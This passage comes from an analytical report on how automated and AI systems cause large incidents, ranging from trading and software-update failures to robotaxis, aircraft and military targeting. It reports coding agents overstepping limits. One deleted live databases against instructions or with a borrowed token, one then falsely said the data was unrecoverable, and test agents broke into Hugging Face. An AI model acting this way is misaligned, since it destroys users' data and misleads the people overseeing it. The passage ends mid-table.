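2. In 2005, Knight moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked.
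5. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server received the signal and started Power Peg.

The server received 212 customer orders and kept trading after it had filled them, because its software no longer tracked when orders were complete. Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

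Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. Once trading began, engineers suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers as well.

Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so a wrong diagnosis was expensive. Exchanges cancelled trades in only the six stocks with the largest price movements. Knight needed a $400 million rescue within days and merged with a rival the following year.

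### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon, which runs so deep inside Windows that a crash in Falcon can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out new rules for recognising attacks. The template for these rules had 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. The mismatch had done no harm before because earlier rules didn't use the last input. One of the new rules did, which made Falcon read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking software also had a fault and had passed the new rules.

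CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file had by then crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of those running Windows. Many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 per cent of the 8.5 million computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed.

Withdrawing the file did not repair computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to restart many of them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take more than 2 million hours of work. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest 500 American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

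Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they examined. CrowdStrike rejected their method, and the researchers did not measure whether any patients were harmed.

Knight's losses stopped growing soon after it shut down the software and sold its unwanted positions. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update almost as quickly, but its customers' losses went on for days. Estimates of how large an incident could become should therefore account for the time it takes to repair a fault as well as the time it takes to detect it.

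### The flash crash and circuit breakers

Automated systems can also do damage by reacting to each other. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index of large companies was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, on the day.

The SEC and the regulator of futures markets attributed much of the fall to a program that was selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts that track share prices. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and resold them to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

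A safeguard at the Chicago exchange then stopped futures trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 share trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their earlier level.

Circuit breakers stop trading automatically when prices move too far. If the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, US share trading normally stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13 per cent, and at 20 per cent the market closes for the day. An individual large company's shares also generally can't trade at more than 5 per cent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in those shares pauses for five minutes. The pause gives people time to find out whether bad news or a faulty program is moving the price.

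A circuit breaker reacts to price changes, so it can miss a company that is losing large sums by trading at fairly normal prices. Knight's trades helped to move 75 of the 154 stocks involved by more than 5 per cent. A circuit breaker set to trigger at 5 per cent might have missed the other 79.

Most computer systems don't have even this much protection. A company's servers, for example, don't usually pause for five minutes when a person or program deletes files unusually fast.

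### Agents that damage live systems

Coding agents now work on computers that hold companies' live data, and they have repeatedly deleted some of it. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from the company Replit had deleted a database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. It also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. In September 2026, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

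The best-documented case happened on Friday 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. A login detail didn't match, and the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a "volume", a storage area at the hosting company Railway.

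The agent needed a token, a kind of password that lets a program give commands to a service, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the deletion of live data. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. Within nine seconds PocketOS had lost its live database. Its backups were in the same volume and disappeared too.

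Crane detected the problem quickly and contacted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes, but that was too late to help. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the missing records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

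By 27 April, Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, and Railway has now applied the same delay to deletion commands sent by programs.

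The two companies disagree about the permissions. Crane says every Railway token gave full control and that nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Social media users also criticised Crane, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*.

Crane emphasizes a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence about why it deleted the volume, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened. The confession does show that the agent's instructions banned destructive commands, but no separate control enforced the ban. The Therac-25's makers had likewise relied on software to do the job of an independent safety limit.

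Amazon and its critics have similarly disagreed about what caused an outage in December 2025. Engineers at Amazon's cloud division had let its coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Reuters' *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*. Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It added that the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Both explanations could be true, because the interruption would not have happened if permissions had been tighter or if the agent had left the environment alone.

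Nobody knows how often agents do this kind of damage. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, October 2026) covered a report suggesting that four in five organisations had suffered outages because of AI code. An organisation with one brief outage counts the same in that figure as one with fifty. Most large organisations have also had outages caused by human code, so the figure can't show whether AI code fails more often.

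Agents may soon have more control over live systems. Boris Tane, who has founded a company based on the idea, argues that agents should respond first when something breaks and call a person only when they can't fix it. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, likens this to automating a control system with some of the most complex software ever built, and expects strange new failures. Human engineers can also make an outage worse, as Knight's did, so agents should be compared with the people who now respond to alerts.

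An error as large as the one at PocketOS would have to happen at thousands of companies to do as much harm as the CrowdStrike outage, and the errors would probably happen on different days. An AI agent at a supplier such as Railway or Amazon is more dangerous, because one command could affect all of the supplier's customers.

Some faults last for days. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data. The intrusion peaked between 11 and 13 July 2026, and OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

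### The outages of November 2026

In the six days from 12 November 2026, Microsoft, the US air traffic network, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency all had serious outages. United Airlines and Apple also had problems. Many people suspected cyberattacks or rogue AI, but officials said they had no evidence of an attack.

Wall Street executives and the NSA then gave members of Congress a different explanation, that rushed fixes for security flaws found by AI models had overwhelmed their systems. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes this account to three unnamed people who spoke to The Washington Sun. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the office of Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also linked botched fixes to the NSA and bank outages.

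Companies are under pressure to fix software flaws quickly. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff fix flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Waiting is also dangerous, because attackers have similar tools.

More fixes mean more chances to break something. If each fix independently has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a serious outage, 170 fixes have a 1.7 per cent chance of causing at least one, and 1,400 have a 13 per cent chance. The true increase could be larger, because staff have less time to test each fix. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a fix sees the AI's recommendation but not the other systems it affects.

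The organisations' own explanations fit this account to very different degrees:

| Organisation | Disruption | Its explanation | Fit with the rushed-fix account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12 November | Email down for almost 24 hours | A hidden defect, extra traffic and missing server capacity | Poor |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 13 November | Flights grounded for almost five hours | A router replacement that flooded an old network | Poor |
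| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Payments and online banking delayed for hours | A software bug | Possible |
| NSA, 17 November | Classified internal network disrupted | "Scheduled routine maintenance" | Good |

Microsoft's failure began with a defect in a fix that the company introduced in July 2026, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Microsoft rolled the fix out over several weeks and saw no problem for more than three months. Its tests had missed the defect partly because they used less powerful servers. On 12 November, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meetings service, to the servers that also handled email, when about 14 per cent of those servers' capacity was already out of service.

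During a global Microsoft outage, the system sent the work of failed servers to the ones still running, which then failed too. More than 80 per cent of servers stopped responding in less than two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Restarted servers failed again under the waiting traffic. Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages and ruled out AI tools as a cause, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

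Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* says more than 450 million Microsoft users lost email, but that figure looks more like the total number of subscribers. ITPro reported that millions of users lost email.

The FAA's failure began when a contractor replacing obsolete equipment switched a copper connection to fibre at a site in Arkansas. The network began receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which destabilised older equipment and affected 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the fault. The Straits Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* gives more than 18,000, which may include later days. The root cause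 was still unknown on 16 November, but nothing in the FAA's account involves a flaw found by AI.

The evidence on Chase is thinner. Boston 25 News' *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks* reports that the bank called the outage an isolated incident caused by a bug. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* cites a Fox Business report in which an FBI official traced the outage to software that Chase had released that day. The release could have been a security fix or an ordinary update.

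The NSA described its outage only as a "temporary degradation" during maintenance, according to Associated Press' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*. But Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked it to a fix for flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *NSA internal network used to share classified information faces an outage*. In his reported remarks, Clayton didn't say whether AI found those flaws.

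The rushed-fix account is therefore strongest for the NSA and weakest for Microsoft and the FAA, which had two of the most disruptive outages. Even if the account is correct about the danger, it may explain little of that week's damage.

### Whether an indirect cause makes an AI incident

Suppose an AI model correctly finds a serious flaw in a bank's software. The bank writes a fix overnight and skips most of its tests, and the fix takes down its payment system for a day. Without the model, nobody would have found the flaw that week, so the model counts as a cause under the usual test. But the model made no error, and the bank could have tested the fix properly.

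The European definition of a serious incident covers indirect harm, but it refers to "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system". A model that finds a real flaw hasn't malfunctioned, so the bank's outage would probably fall outside the definition unless "incident" has a very broad meaning. The PocketOS deletion is easier to classify. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) treats it as an incident because the agent's action directly harmed the company and its customers.

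A fair account of AI's effect would also include the break-ins that the fixes prevented. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. He expects the number of fixes to peak and then decline as companies work through their old flaws.

It makes sense for forecasters to record these outages separately, as harm from the pace of AI-driven change. Counting them as ordinary AI incidents would mean also counting almost any failure in a company that had hurried to respond to AI, but ignoring them would leave out one way that AI can contribute to a large loss even when it works as intended.

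### Agents that trade and pay alike

Central banks have mostly worried that many AI systems will make the same trade at the same time. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that widespread use of similar models could lead firms to take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis. It also said a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Two months earlier, Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve warned that AI agents told to maximise profit could herd, or even arrive at strategies that together manipulate the market.

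In a 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, named market correlation and dependence on a few suppliers among the main risks of AI. Its October 2025 follow-up was mostly about measurement and found that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI.

The warnings are plausible, given how often different models make the same mistakes, but they are mostly about what could happen. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms, only 2 per cent of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. That figure is old for a fast-moving field, and ordinary trading algorithms already act without human approval.

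One experiment is more reassuring. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve, had language models play a trading game that earlier researchers had given to finance professionals. Each player received private information and could see what others had done. The models relied more on their own information and copied the other players less than the professionals had. The researchers could still induce herding by explicitly telling the models to maximise profit.

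The result doesn't remove the central banks' concern, because players in the game had different private information. If a thousand funds give the same news story to the same model, they may all sell without copying anyone.

AI assistants that manage people's savings could also cause a bank run. Suppose a million households let the same assistant keep their savings in a safe account with a good interest rate, and each has $20,000 at the same bank. A false report about the bank could make the assistant move all $20 billion within hours. Bank runs can be this fast without AI, and customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on a single day in March 2023. But an assistant that checks the news every minute would also move the savings of people who would have hesitated or missed the report. Deposit insurance protects the households, but it helps the bank only if the assistant considers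 it when deciding whether to move money. A daily limit on automatic transfers would slow the withdrawals more directly.

Regulators are also paying attention to cyber defence. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, told a congressional hearing in late 2026 that the Fed was working closely with the financial sector to understand how firms use AI to find and fix flaws, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. Acting alike is a risk here too, because if every large bank uses the same model to search the same software, they may all install the same fix in the same week.

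### How large the losses could be

The settings differ most in how easily someone can undo the damage:

| Factor | Agent with access to one company's systems | Update from a widely used supplier | Trading and payment agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | Thousands of files or records in minutes | Millions of computers | Millions of orders or transfers |
| Authority to act | Whatever its tokens allow, sometimes everything | Often complete, because updates install automatically | High within the limits set by firms, banks and exchanges |
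| Shared fault | Usually stays within one company and its customers | Reaches every customer that installs the update | Similar models or data can trigger the same trades |
| Time to detection | Minutes for a deletion, months for a hidden defect | Often minutes, but repairs can take days | Seconds to hours |
| Recourse | Good if separate backups exist | Poor if each machine needs a manual repair | Exchanges cancel some bad trades, but instant payments are usually final |
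| Harm per case | From a lost afternoon to the failure of a small business | Lost work, cancelled flights, delayed medical care | Mostly money, some of it a gain for someone else |

The agent's action at PocketOS looked catastrophic on Friday, but backups limited the harm to a weekend of disruption. Restoring data keeps the loss from growing, though it can't undo the disruption customers have already had.

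Trade cancellation is less reliable. It protected many investors after the flash crash but did little for Knight, because most of Knight's trades took place at prices the exchanges considered acceptable. The $460 million loss was ruinous for Knight's shareholders, but society as a whole lost much less, because much of the money went to the people on the other side of the trades. When a flight is cancelled or payment systems fail for a day, much less of the loss is offset by other people's gains.

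If a large incident is one that causes at least $1 billion in losses from a single event, a faulty update or command at a major supplier is a stronger candidate than anything in debt collection, insurance or housing. CrowdStrike's failure caused more than $5 billion in losses. AI could contribute to such a failure by writing the update, finding the flaw behind it or installing it without approval. The last case would match Goedecke's expectation that an agent would cause the incident, though not in the sector he expected.

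Deaths are less likely to reach 50, because hospitals and air traffic controllers have procedures for working without their computers. When the FAA's network failed, some radar and radio channels kept working, and controllers kept aircraft on the ground. Thousands of people lost their flights, but no deaths have been reported.

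## Vehicles, aircraft and military targeting

A car, an aircraft or a missile can kill people within seconds of an error, so errors in physical settings cause the most harm per case. In civilian use, these errors are also the quickest to detect, because a crash leaves wreckage and usually witnesses. Detection is much slower in war, because the people who hold the records of a mistaken strike are often the ones who ordered it, and outside investigators may not be able to reach the site.

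### How often driverless cars crash

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes how far its cars drive without a human at the wheel. By the end of June 2026 the total was 271.3 million miles. Waymo compares the cars' crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
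| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The company counts its own crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports that federal regulators require. It calculates the crash rate for human drivers from police records and mileage estimates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also raises the human rate to account for the roughly 32 per cent that people don't report to the police.

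The comparison has some weaknesses. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, and human crash rates are higher late at night. Its cities also get little snow. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures don't show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. The top row also depends on very few events. Its percentages imply about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Deaths are rarer still. At the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, only about three people would have died over Waymo's whole distance.

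An independent study supports this. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers excluded duplicate reports and crashes too minor for an ordinary driver to report. According to TechSpot, that left 64 Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 per cent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers.

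The result varied widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. By Waymo's own figures, its injury crash rate in San Francisco was 90 per cent below the human rate. The two analyses don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and kinds of crash, but the size of the advantage depends on the method. For injury crashes across all the cities, the two analyses found nearly the same reduction, 81 and 82 per cent.

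Waymo's record isn't evidence that other companies' robotaxis are safe. Those companies report their crashes but not their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

### A fault in every car at once

An ordinary car crash kills one or two people at most. But every car in a self-driving fleet runs the same software, so all of them can share a dangerous fault even if the fleet's average crash rate is low. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Austin's school district had reported about 20 such cases, none of which caused injuries.

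A fleet can also fail because every car needs help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers, according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2025) said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the requests created a backlog and the delays added to congestion.

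Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo announced that it had suspended the service a little after 7 p.m., about six hours after the power cut began, and had cars back on the road on Sunday afternoon (Mission Local, 2025).

A surge in requests for help can quickly overwhelm a company's staff. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help once an hour, and each request takes a minute to answer. Seventeen staff can keep up. If a blackout makes every car need help six times an hour, the company needs 100 staff, and its 17 can answer only about one request in six.

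Stopping is often the safest response for one robotaxi that can't determine how to proceed, but it may be dangerous when hundreds stop at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) pointed out that stopped robotaxis could block roads in an earthquake, flood or fire. People might then die because an ambulance or fire engine arrived late, even if no robotaxi hit anyone. Waymo responded with a software update that gives every car more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive.

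A fault that made the cars themselves deadly would probably not last long enough to kill more than 50 people. Suppose a bad update makes 5,000 robotaxis cause one death for every 10,000 hours of driving. If each car drives 12 hours a day, six people die on the first day. Passing 50 deaths would take more than eight days, and the company would probably stop the cars after the first or second day. A larger toll would require many cars to fail at the same moment, for instance because an attacker sent them all a command.

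Robots controlled by a language model could share a fault in the same way, and such models have shown poor judgement about physical danger. In a 2025 study in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*, Hundt and colleagues asked several models whether a robot should carry out various instructions. Every model approved at least one that could seriously hurt someone, and most accepted taking a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user. Those models are now old, and approving an instruction in a test does not show that a robot would injure someone. The two delivery-robot crashes that Atherton recorded were far smaller than a mass-casualty event. A robot in a home or warehouse can usually reach only a few people, so a large incident would most likely come from a faulty update to thousands of robots strong enough to kill.

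### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, because of a fault that every aircraft of the type shared. The software involved, called MCAS, followed a fixed rule and contained no AI.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and these tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Each aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down in normal flight. When the pilots corrected this, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

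Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the agreement of the FAA, which certifies aircraft. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia encountered the fault without knowing what it was. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. The next morning, a different crew took off in the same aircraft and brought the nose back up more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

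Nine days later, the FAA warned airlines that a bad sensor could push the nose down and reminded pilots of the existing procedure for a runaway tail stabilizer. That December, it estimated that the fault, if nobody fixed it, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime of several decades, or roughly one every two or three years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

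The second crash came on 10 March 2019. The Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the motor, as the warning advised, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail by hand. All 157 people on board died. The United States grounded the MAX on 13 March, 135 days after the first crash and after most other countries had done so. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and doesn't keep pushing the nose down.

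Detecting a crash quickly does not guarantee that its cause will be removed quickly. News of the Lion Air crash spread within hours, and Boeing and the FAA suspected MCAS within days, but the plane stayed in service. Regulators are reluctant to ground an airliner after one crash because doing so takes aircraft away from dozens of airlines. A robotaxi company can stop its own fleet with a single command, although it loses money by doing so.

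### From data to a strike

Armed forces call the process that leads to a strike the "kill chain". In the American version, analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders each have a chance to stop a mistake:

1. Analysts study satellite images, intercepted messages and other intelligence, and record a site in a database, for example as a naval base.
2. Planners select sites for a target list and rank them.
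3. Specialists check the images and estimate the danger to civilians, and lawyers review whether an attack would be legal.
4. A commander approves the strike and assigns a unit and a weapon.
5. A crew launches the weapon, and analysts assess the damage.

The US military now does much of this work in the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The system combines more than 150 sources of data, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. It also picks the unit best placed to attack a target and proposes routes and munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

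Time pressure is most dangerous during review and approval, because software can speed up the preparation of a target list far more than a lawyer's review of it. According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign against Iran in 2026, said AI could do in seconds work that once took hours or days, but that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". His forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and he described the campaign as nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

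If ten teams had to review 1,000 targets in 24 hours, they could spend about 14 minutes on each. Staff had probably examined many of the Iranian sites years earlier, which saves time, but the last careful review may be out of date.

According to Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier, cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In the same data, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old and cover only object recognition. A strike can also go wrong when Maven identifies a building correctly but the database is wrong about who uses it.

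### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Earlier automated weapons showed that human oversight may add little when there is no time to check. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. The Patriot used conventional software, not modern AI.

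The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as a missile attacking the battery's radar. The rules for recognising such missiles were too broad, and the aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and limited contact with headquarters, which might have told them the Tornado was friendly.

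A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust its software. The task force also pointed to the many chances for error, since coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, while Iraq fired only a handful of ballistic missiles that the Patriots engaged. If there were ten real missiles and the system mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms and ten true ones. A crew that fired at every alarm would then be firing at friendly aircraft more than a quarter of the time, even though the system was right about 99.99 per cent of friendly flights.

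### Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call published the best-known account of AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli army disputes it. The officers described a system called Lavender, which rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. They said it had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people, and that an internal check found it was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. They also said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

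At those rates, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked. One officer could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks. Checking each person's sex would catch few of the errors.

The army said it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify each target. It has acknowledged using another system, the Gospel, to recommend targets quickly. The use of software to help choose targets in Gaza is therefore well documented, but the 10 per cent error rate and the 20-second reviews remain allegations. If the officers are right, AI-assisted targeting in Gaza caused far more than 50 deaths in total, even though a human approved every strike.

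### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, by the Los Angeles Times count. Iranian state media gave a total of 168.

The main official findings come from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which in September 2026 found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission concluded that US forces had failed to verify the target and had acted recklessly, which it considered worse than negligence. It also found that the school was the intended point of impact and that the missiles had not strayed from the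 neighbouring military compound, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. The findings concern the failure to verify the target, which planners have a duty to do whatever software they use.

The Pentagon has not published its own investigation. In October, senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

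The evidence on AI's role therefore comes mostly from unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon investigation and spoke to Bloomberg. By their account, the military's main database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images show that walls had separated the school from the base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. The old entry went into Maven, and the school became a recommended target for the first day.

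The officials said some staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag out-of-date information. Palantir responded that it isn't responsible for finding flaws in the intelligence and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-checks the intelligence behind each target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, which suggests that having the check earlier could have helped prevent such a mistake.

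The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess the danger to civilians by about 90 per cent. The team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, shrank from ten people to one, and nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but were not compulsory, and it isn't clear that one would have caught the error.

Other reporting gives AI a much smaller role. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the analysts who had built the target list over many years. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school. His article appeared in March, months before the officials involved in the investigation spoke to Bloomberg.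 In both accounts, people failed to correct an old record, but the accounts differ on whether those people would have been more careful without Maven.

The most serious allegation is that a language model chose the school. Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to earlier reports that The Decoder summarised. Nobody has publicly shown that Claude suggested the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* noted that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school.

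### Whether an approved strike is an AI incident

People who would leave Minab out of the AI incident records have good reasons. A commander approved the strike, and the wrong database entry was a human failure. American forces have made a very similar mistake without AI. In May 1999, they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had used outdated maps to locate the intended target and the databases meant to protect embassies had the wrong address. Blaming AI could also let the people who skipped the checks avoid responsibility.

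Those who would count such a strike as an AI incident can point out that a signature doesn't prove anyone examined the target. If approval were enough to exclude a strike, an army could keep all its strikes out of the count by having an officer sign every recommendation, however quickly. AI can also raise the number of mistakes by letting a force strike more targets, even if no single decision gets worse. If 1 per cent of targets are wrong, a force that strikes 1,000 sites makes ten mistakes, while one that has time to prepare only 300 makes three.

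The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened anyway, which here depends on what planners would have done without Maven. With older tools and the same faulty database, they might still have put the school on the list. But slower work might have kept it off the first day's list, or led someone to compare a recent image with the old entry. The published evidence isn't enough to tell which would have happened. Minab is most accurately described as a mass-casualty incident in which AI was reportedly involved but has not been shown to be a cause. Even if the Pentagon's report shows that AI was a cause, the commander and the planners would still share responsibility.

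The laws with official thresholds are little help here, because the EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes and California's SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government. If Claude did help select the school, Goedecke's reason for leaving out military targeting would no longer apply, and the first large incident involving a language model would already have happened.

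### Deaths in a single event

The settings differ greatly in how many people one uncorrected error can kill:

| Factor | Driverless cars | Boeing 737 MAX | AI-assisted targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | Millions of miles a month | Hundreds of aircraft flying daily | Up to 1,000 targets in a day |
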